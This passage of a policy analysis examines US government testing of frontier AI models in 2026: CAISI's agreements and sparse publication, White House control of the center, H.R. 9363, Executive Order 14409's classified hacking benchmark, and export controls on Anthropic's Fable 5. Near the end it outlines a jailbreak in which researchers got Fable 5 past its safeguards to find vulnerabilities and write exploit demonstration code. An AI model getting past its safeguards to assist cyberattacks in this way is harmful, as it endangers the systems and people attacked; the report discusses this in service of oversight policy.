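The Grok 4.6 card is the most interesting case because xAI had no known history of government testing and published the card three months after signing. SpaceXAI lists four hacking tests and seven biology and chemistry tests in the card's contents, but no section on government testing. It credits outside companies by name for many results in programming, engineering and office work, so it evidently has no general objection to naming testers. One of the biology tests comes from LAB-Bench, a question set that US government testers used in 2024, but anyone can run those questions.

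CAISI may still have tested Grok 4.6. The agreement might keep such tests confidential, or SpaceXAI might not have thought them worth a section. But a customer who looks through the card's contents will find no sign of the testing that NIST announced in May.

Five days after publishing the card, SpaceXAI issued a revision that corrected several scores, including one for hacking and one for self-harm. The company deserves credit for correcting the errors openly. But if CAISI had run its own version of the hacking test and the company had published that result too, readers could have checked SpaceXAI's original hacking score against CAISI's.

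Park reported that SpaceXAI launched the preceding model, Grok 4.5, without a model card. SpaceXAI has since made one available, so either the card came after the launch or Park missed it. The card's stated primary purpose was to describe what the model could do and where it was most useful, which makes it closer to a product guide than to a safety report.

Meta was apparently still outside the program when it published an evaluation report of more than 100 pages for its Muse Spark 1.1 model in July 2026. The report covered how the model behaved during training and deployment, and included "pre-deployment interviews" with the model. These company assessments cannot replace tests by people with access to classified knowledge of weapons. Still, Meta disclosed a good deal without an agreement, and its report was much longer than the card published by SpaceXAI, which had signed one. CAISI agreements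 give government testers a way to see a model, but each company still decides how much to tell the public.

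## Who receives the results

Test results can go to the company that made the model, other US agencies, UK AISI and the public. The company has always received the most detail. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI received initial findings before they released their models, and in 2025 Anthropic was fixing weaknesses while government testers looked for more. In May 2026, NIST described the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so a company could still choose not to act on a finding.

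No public record shows a company rejecting advice from the American testers, but such a record would be unlikely to exist even if a company had done so. Neither side has to publish the advice or the response, and a company has little reason to disclose a weakness it chose not to fix.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a classified process, separate from the CAISI agreements, for measuring models' hacking ability. According to a letter that month by Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit a model and not learn the results. Companies presumably still receive the results of CAISI's own tests under the agreements.

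### Other agencies and the TRAINS Taskforce

In 2024, experts from other agencies were already helping with particular tests. The institute gave this cooperation a permanent form on November 20, 2024, when it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

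- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce covers more subjects than the institute's published tests did, including nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Members can therefore both supply and receive information. For example, a laboratory that writes questions about nuclear materials and helps run the test will see the model's answers.

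By May 2026, according to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. NIST did not name the newcomers, and the growth is hard to measure because it is unclear whether NIST counts the National Security Agency, for example, separately from the Defense Department.

NIST's announcement of the May agreements says that agencies give feedback to CAISI through the taskforce, but it doesn't explain which results they get in return. CAISI has published no rules on this. A company might reasonably want such rules, because several taskforce members have interests beyond research. The Defense Department buys AI and was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. An intelligence agency might see a use for a weakness that the company would want to fix.

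### What classified testing allows and conceals

A classified environment consists of rooms, computers and staff approved for handling state secrets. Agencies need one when the test itself would reveal secrets. Suppose officials want to know whether a model could help a country build a nuclear weapon. The most informative questions concern the steps at which most such programs fail, and a foreign government could learn from a list of those questions where to concentrate its efforts. The people marking the answers also need to know the correct ones. The model's output may be secret too, since the US government treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret even when someone outside government works it out.

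If the scores are secret too, outsiders cannot tell a model that did well from one that nobody tested. A company that learns only the broad subject of a failure could block the whole subject, including a lot of harmless physics, or guess which part worried the testers.

Errors are also harder to catch in a classified report, because only the few people cleared to read it could find them. The 2024 report on o1 gave two conflicting scores for one British hacking test, which readers could notice because the testers had published the report.

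The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that, in the classified process under Trump's June order, the National Security Agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert checking either step. The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies.

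This would be a sensible way to catch technical errors without releasing secrets. It would be a weaker check on the government, because the centers work under Defense Department contracts, and the public would still not see the results.

### The British institute's uncertain place

CAISI and UK AISI kept working together after NIST left the British institute out of its May 2026 announcement. In July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model, they published a joint report on the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

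Britain also has its own arrangements with developers. UK AISI describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Each memorandum includes a commitment to work with the institute. The British testers therefore don't need CAISI to pass on its findings, though they still depend on American companies being willing to hand over models and the American government not objecting.

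In April 2026, UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That same week, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

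Anthropic did not directly explain the decision. It wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access. The British Cabinet Office said only that the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Ross Kelly (2026) wrote of fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist".

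A restriction to US organizations does not fully explain this. As Ticong pointed out, Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, but UK AISI was still able to test it. The July incident during UK AISI's tests happened in between and may have contributed, although neither side has said so.

Another possible explanation emerged later that month, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a senior US official who explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's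 *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports another stated reason, that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

If the policy applied to every new model, it would also have covered Mythos 5.1. The British test of Astra doesn't disprove this, because American officials may have finished with Astra first. An American request is probably the best explanation for what happened with Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic linked wider access to its talks with the government. But no public source shows that officials had made one by September 1.

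The administration had requested a delay rather than a permanent ban. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Each company still decides whether to share a model.

### How many evaluations the public has seen

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's list of publications appears to include full reports on only five model evaluations up to that date, three of them of Chinese models. By early December the total was eight, including six of Chinese models.

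| Published | Model | Developer | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | Before release |
| December 18, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Before release |
| September 30, 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | After release |
| November 2025 or later | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | After release |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | After release |
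| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | After release |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Moonshot AI, China | After launch, before the public could download it |
| After August 14, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | After release |

CAISI had therefore published about one in eight of its evaluations by May 2026, or slightly more if it counted each DeepSeek model separately. It has not defined what it counts as an evaluation or listed the unpublished ones. Some of those roughly 35 evaluations may be of Chinese models rather than American ones. If CAISI started counting when it took that name in June 2025, all the evaluations it had published were of Chinese models.

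CAISI needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, because their developers had made them available to everyone. Its reports on them can be quite detailed, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. It rates the model's general ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. CAISI compared prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost between 53% less and 41% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the task, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

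Some results for American models become public as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. In the joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so 20 times on average. The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards turned off, which normally requires the company's help. They published the results as averages and did not name the models.

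### The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the June 2 order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials who gave the instruction included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and were increasingly concerned that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

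The concern about Mythos fits poorly with what CAISI had been publishing. Its last report on an unreleased American model, o1, had come eighteen months earlier, and its more recent reports covered Chinese models that anyone could download. Officials may, however, have wanted to prevent a report on Mythos that CAISI was planning.

On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported a role for the National Security Agency and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

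Four days later, Senator Ted Budd's office used a stronger headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). But both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of Chinese models, so the administration could have met most of his request without releasing anything about an American model.

Cairncross and Kratsios do not appear to have replied publicly. CAISI resumed publishing, at least in part, when it released its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, three weeks after the letter. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. Officials may have lifted the pause or exempted Chinese models from it, but they have not said which.

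Besides its assessments of Chinese models, the center, by then called CAISSI, was still publishing work on methods in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, was therefore too broad in saying that the center had "stopped publishing its research". In October, Scale AI released a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, developed through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) No full report on an American model has appeared since December 2024.

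### What CAISI could safely publish

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. An attack that gets around a model's safeguards is dangerous until the company fixes them, and it may also work on competitors' models. A detailed report could reveal how a company's filters work. Test questions can become less useful once published. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company that expects embarrassing publicity can offer less access or withdraw.

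Unfavorable results could make companies less willing to cooperate with testers, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic kept working with the testers after their 2024 report showed how easily attackers could defeat Claude's safeguards. A worse result might have put more strain on that cooperation.

Officials also accept some of these risks when the model is Chinese. CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable freely downloadable model when it came out and that it would help to develop cyberattacks. A criminal could find that information useful, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If an American model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can repair the safeguards or cut off a user. If warning buyers justifies publishing the finding about GLM-5.2, it is hard to see why a similar finding about an American model must always stay secret.

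Buyers would benefit if CAISI published evaluations of American models. A business can read CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek but not one of the American model it is more likely to use. Federal agencies have more help, because CAISI has an MOU with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluations during procurement.

Openness would also let outsiders check the testers. Jake Taylor, whose biography credits him with establishing CAISI and who now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that powerful AI needs regular testing against public safety standards that people can interpret. He compares safety with mathematics, where outsiders can check an AI system's proof. The Associated Press reported concern that officials might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Regular publication would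 make such changes harder to hide, which matters more because CAISI also has instructions to promote American AI.

Most of the harm from publishing the results comes from particular details, so CAISI could remove those and publish the rest. The division below is a judgment based on what the testers and companies have already released.

| Finding | Could CAISI publish it? | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
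| Which model it tested, when, for what, and with which safeguards | Yes, once the model is public | The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 |
| Overall scores on hacking tests | Usually, after release | The 2024 reports, and averages for American models in the Kimi K3 report |
| A weakness the company has repaired | Yes, in outline | OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent attack |
| A weakness that still works | No, or only the fact that one exists | The Claude report gave success rates for its attacks |
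| Working attack instructions and private test questions | No | None |
| How a company's safeguards work inside | Only with the company's consent | Anthropic's 2025 account of its filters |
| Results of classified tests | Perhaps the general subject and the fact that a test took place | None |

Biology results are the hardest to fit into this scheme. A would-be attacker could use a high score to choose a model, and the score might remain accurate for as long as the model is available. In 2024, UK AISI published its hacking scores but withheld its biology results. CAISI could at least confirm that it had run such tests and given the company the findings before release.

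## Who directs the testing body

A company that gives the government access to an unreleased model has good reason to care who directs the testers. Those officials can decide which models to test, which agencies see the results and whether the results are made public. They might also want to use the findings against the company in a dispute. The test's value also depends on who directs the testers, because a good result means little if an official could have had a bad one rewritten.

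The center's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the president. No law protects the center from presidential orders, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Its testers had some distance from the president because they worked several levels down in an agency known for measurement, but that distance shrank during 2026.

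### Two directors in one month

In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic was in court over its dispute with the Defense Department.

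It was reasonable to object to Burns because he would have overseen tests of unreleased models from his former employer and its competitors. Governments usually handle such conflicts by keeping an official out of particular decisions, though. Past work for a developer evidently did not rule out a senior post, since Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, had once led model alignment work at OpenAI. The removal therefore looks more like a consequence of the quarrel with Anthropic than of a general rule about conflicts of interest. Nothing public suggests that the quarrel affected how the center tested Anthropic's models.

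Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns, according to the Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science policy director Michael Kratsios, to manage the center jointly with him. This emerged only in October, when a senior Commerce official told The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized that story. The official may have wanted to present Commerce as the cooperative side, because by then the department had spent months in a dispute with the White House over AI testing.

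### The missing announcement

On May 8, CAISI took down the web page that had announced the three new agreements three days earlier, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). When Reuters checked the link on May 11, it led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website (Rozen, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

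The Washington Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House, as Uren recounts. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI staff were told to remove the page but not why.

It is unclear whether NIST restored the page. No news report appears to describe its return, and on August 13 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, was still asking Lutnick to justify the removal. He set a September 1 deadline, but there seems to be no public reply. Deleting the page hid little, because NIST had also sent an email bulletin and reporters had already quoted the announcement.

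The agreements probably survived. Taking down a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and neither the government nor any of the three companies is known to have withdrawn. On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued against it. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Sacks argued, among other things, that leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. So people close to the president were still treating the agreements as real nearly two weeks after the page came down.

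Two people familiar with CAISI's work also told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models. The article's only example is an Anthropic model, which CAISI would have tested under Anthropic's older agreement. There is no comparable public evidence of tests on models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

### Commerce against the National Cyber Director

The page disappeared during what the Post's sources called a "knife fight" over who should evaluate new models. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. Officials who supported the proposal were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. They argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models before release.

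Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests. They also expected other countries to regard the testing as a weapon. A third group, aides close to the industry, opposed almost any new oversight.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, lost influence over AI testing. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order he signed on June 2 assigned classified testing of models' hacking ability to the Treasury and two security agencies. A week later, news broke that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing.

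The Commerce Department regained some influence within days, but its testers at CAISI did not. In June, Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic, which took its most advanced models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said this put him back among the most influential officials on AI. Fall attended technical meetings, and his staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among Cabinet members, presidential aides and business leaders.

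The security side was divided too. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was responding too slowly. Bessent was among those pushing hardest for action even though he runs an economic department, so the dispute was not simply between cautious security officials and permissive economic ones.

The proposed intelligence center does not appear to exist, but in October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

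### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, also became acting director of CAISI. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by November 8. Khanna's letter lists both Fall and Burns among the directors the White House reportedly ousted, but the other public accounts describe only Fall's resignation and give no reason for it.

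By October the center had its second new name under Trump, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with a new list of duties, but this one seems mainly to have adopted the president's preferred term for AI. The center remained at NIST, and FedScoop reported that it was continuing the work with Scale AI that began under a 2025 research agreement.

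On October 12, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials, whom it did not name, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

The Associated Press then reported on November 8 that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The two stories may describe the same arrangement, but they differ on how far it went. Moving three managers would leave most testers where they were, while an informal reporting line could affect more of the staff. Because that line is informal, outsiders cannot know what the White House may ask for or whether the acting director can refuse.

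Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and tone down its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. No one has produced an example of an altered finding. The strongest grounds for concern are the removal of Burns and the order to stop publishing, since in both cases the White House reportedly overrode the center without explaining why.

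Other people told the AP that the new arrangement could also help the center, since being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. It would benefit from both. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026, and according to Transformer, half of a two-year $10 million federal loan raised that to about $15 million. The British institute has six to eight times as much, depending on whether the loan is counted. CAISI's findings also had little effect in June, when its managers were several steps removed from the people making the decisions.

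The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it cited Trump's new AI task force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership. The remark about coordination in October is therefore the closest thing to a public defense of the change, but it does not resolve the question of independence.

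### The case for the security agencies

Some people would go further and have the security agencies lead the tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) employs experts in breaking into and defending computer systems. It knows from secret sources what foreign hackers can already do, which testers need to know to judge how much a model would add to those abilities. Its staff and buildings are already cleared for classified work. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, called the agency's expertise "critical" for judging the national security risks of leading models.

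This argument is much stronger for hacking than for other dangers. Uren favored using the intelligence agencies' skills, but noted that the NSA is not the place to look for expertise in biological and chemical weapons. He concluded that intelligence agencies should take part without running the whole process.

The NSA may also prefer to exploit a weakness that a company would want to fix. Commerce's warning that companies would stay away is harder to assess. The NSA was already using at least one leading developer's model, Mythos, by May, but a company may be more willing to supply the agency with a tool than to let it test its models.

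Cairncross's office could not easily run the tests. Congress created it in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy, and it has about 85 employees. Frazier notes that Cairncross told senators he had no technical background in cybersecurity, and that the office has few powers beyond those the president gives it. Frazier wants Congress to strengthen it as a coordinator. NIST could still run the model tests under that arrangement, with the classified parts going to agencies equipped for them.

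### Putting the center into law

The center still has no basis in statute, so a Commerce Secretary could close it. Brookings argued in March 2025 that Congress should authorize it permanently, fund it adequately and staff it with nonpartisan technical experts. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Lawmakers tried several times in 2026 to legislate on the center. In February, senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would establish it at NIST. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But it would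 also override state AI laws for three years, and Transformer judged that this left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

Obernolte then gave the center its own bill, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 on June 25. The bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. The table compares the position in late 2026 with the version of the bill that Obernolte offered to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

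| | Late 2026 | Under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At the Commerce Secretary's discretion | Required by law for five years |
| Director | Acting director only; the White House reportedly removed Burns | The Commerce Secretary appoints one within three months; no fixed term |
| Publication | White House officials reportedly ordered a halt in June | The director may publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate" |
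| Link to the White House | Reported informal line | A seat in White House discussions of AI policy, and the right to send advice directly |
| Companies' information | Terms unpublished | Exempt from public records requests; no publication without consent; no use in regulating the company |
| Annual funding | Up to $10 million, plus the loan | Up to $20 million |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |

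The bill would help the center survive more than it would make it independent. It would not have protected Burns, because it does not restrict the grounds for dismissing a director. If the White House can have the director dismissed, it can also influence what the director publishes. Still, the bill would give the decision about what to publish to a named official, who could cite the law when resisting pressure.

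Companies would probably welcome the limits on using their information, which would remove one risk of volunteering for tests, but those limits could also make it harder for officials to act on an alarming result.

The money in the table is not guaranteed, because an authorization only sets an amount that Congress may later provide. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and Obernolte both thought $20 million was too low. Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer's sources gave a different reason, a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specialists hired outside normal government pay rules. That limit may matter as much as the budget, because the center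 recruits from the same small pool of people as the companies it tests.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. H.R. 9363 would only allow the Commerce Secretary to study moving the center elsewhere within the department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a national AI laboratory attached to Commerce. If an outside contractor ran the laboratory, as is usual for federally funded research centers, the White House would find it harder to dismiss individual testers, though it could still influence the contract.

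The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 since then. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus on November 19 that plans to promote bipartisan legislation (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). They have little time to pass anything before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

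## What the government can do when a model looks dangerous

If CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into power companies' networks, the agreements allow its testers to warn the developer and other agencies. No publicly known term lets them delay or stop the release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, a summary of the May 2026 deals, describes early access and evaluation but no such power. A secret clause granting it is possible but unlikely, because the agreements are probably non-binding and CAISI has no regulatory powers.

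During 2026 the Trump administration also tried to influence releases in other ways. It created a separate system of early access, used export controls against one company, asked another to hold back a model, and obtained a joint promise from six companies to police themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and its full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which deals with new models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework for early access. The departments were the Treasury; the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

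The system is meant to work as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. They choose a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
3. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
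4. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The company and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Whether a model is covered depends entirely on the secret threshold. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying systems by risk. The definition is also limited to hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could test it under its agreements.

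The 30 days end when other partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. Under the order, it could give the government access from August 2. Under the wording NIST used for the 2024 agreements, access at any time before October 1 would count as being before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer only three days. An earlier draft, which Trump did not sign, allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

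The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, consults on the design of the test and the framework. But Commerce is not among the departments and officials that the order tells the NSA's director to consult when deciding whether a particular model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes this decision. CAISI could still help with the tests, because the order lets the lead departments work with other agencies "as appropriate".

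The order is less clear about who decides whether a company sees its results. Senator Budd read it as giving that decision to the NSA's director. The text says only that the agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director, but that phrase could refer only to whether a model is covered.

The order sets no consequence for a bad result. Instead, it seems designed to give defenders a head start. In another section, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A month's notice helps with this work even if the company releases the model on schedule.

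Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system. The order's final section preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

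### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to define covered models, the Congressional Research Service noted. They reportedly finished the framework early that month but declined to publish it, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

On September 9, a coalition of AI policy groups asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups praised the administration's aims but objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. Several senators had also asked for information. By mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer: which models it covers, who has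 been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK government's AISI.

The benchmark may need to stay secret for the same reasons as other classified tests, but the case for hiding the framework is weaker. An attacker would learn little from rules on how a company applies, how long a review takes or how to dispute a decision. The companies taking part have presumably seen such rules, but their customers, smaller competitors and the public cannot tell whether any exist.

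The secrecy also makes it hard to say how the framework fits with CAISI's agreements. A company could submit the same model to CAISI under its agreement and to the security agencies under the framework. The government may have combined the two reviews, or the company may have to go through both.

### Export controls against Anthropic

The most forceful intervention so far came while officials were still writing the framework. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

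Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

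The administration reportedly tried persuasion first. The Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a digest of press reports. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a similar account and said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks.

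At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Export rules can apply inside the country because they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Transformer thought officials had expected this and wanted Fable off the market altogether.

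Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

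Anthropic's later tests supported its argument that the finding was minor. The company wrote that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also wrote that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new.

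But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials had a reasonable worry beyond this one technique. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic itself considered the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public. Fable's safety therefore depended on its safeguards, and even a minor successful attack on them might suggest that a more serious one was possible.

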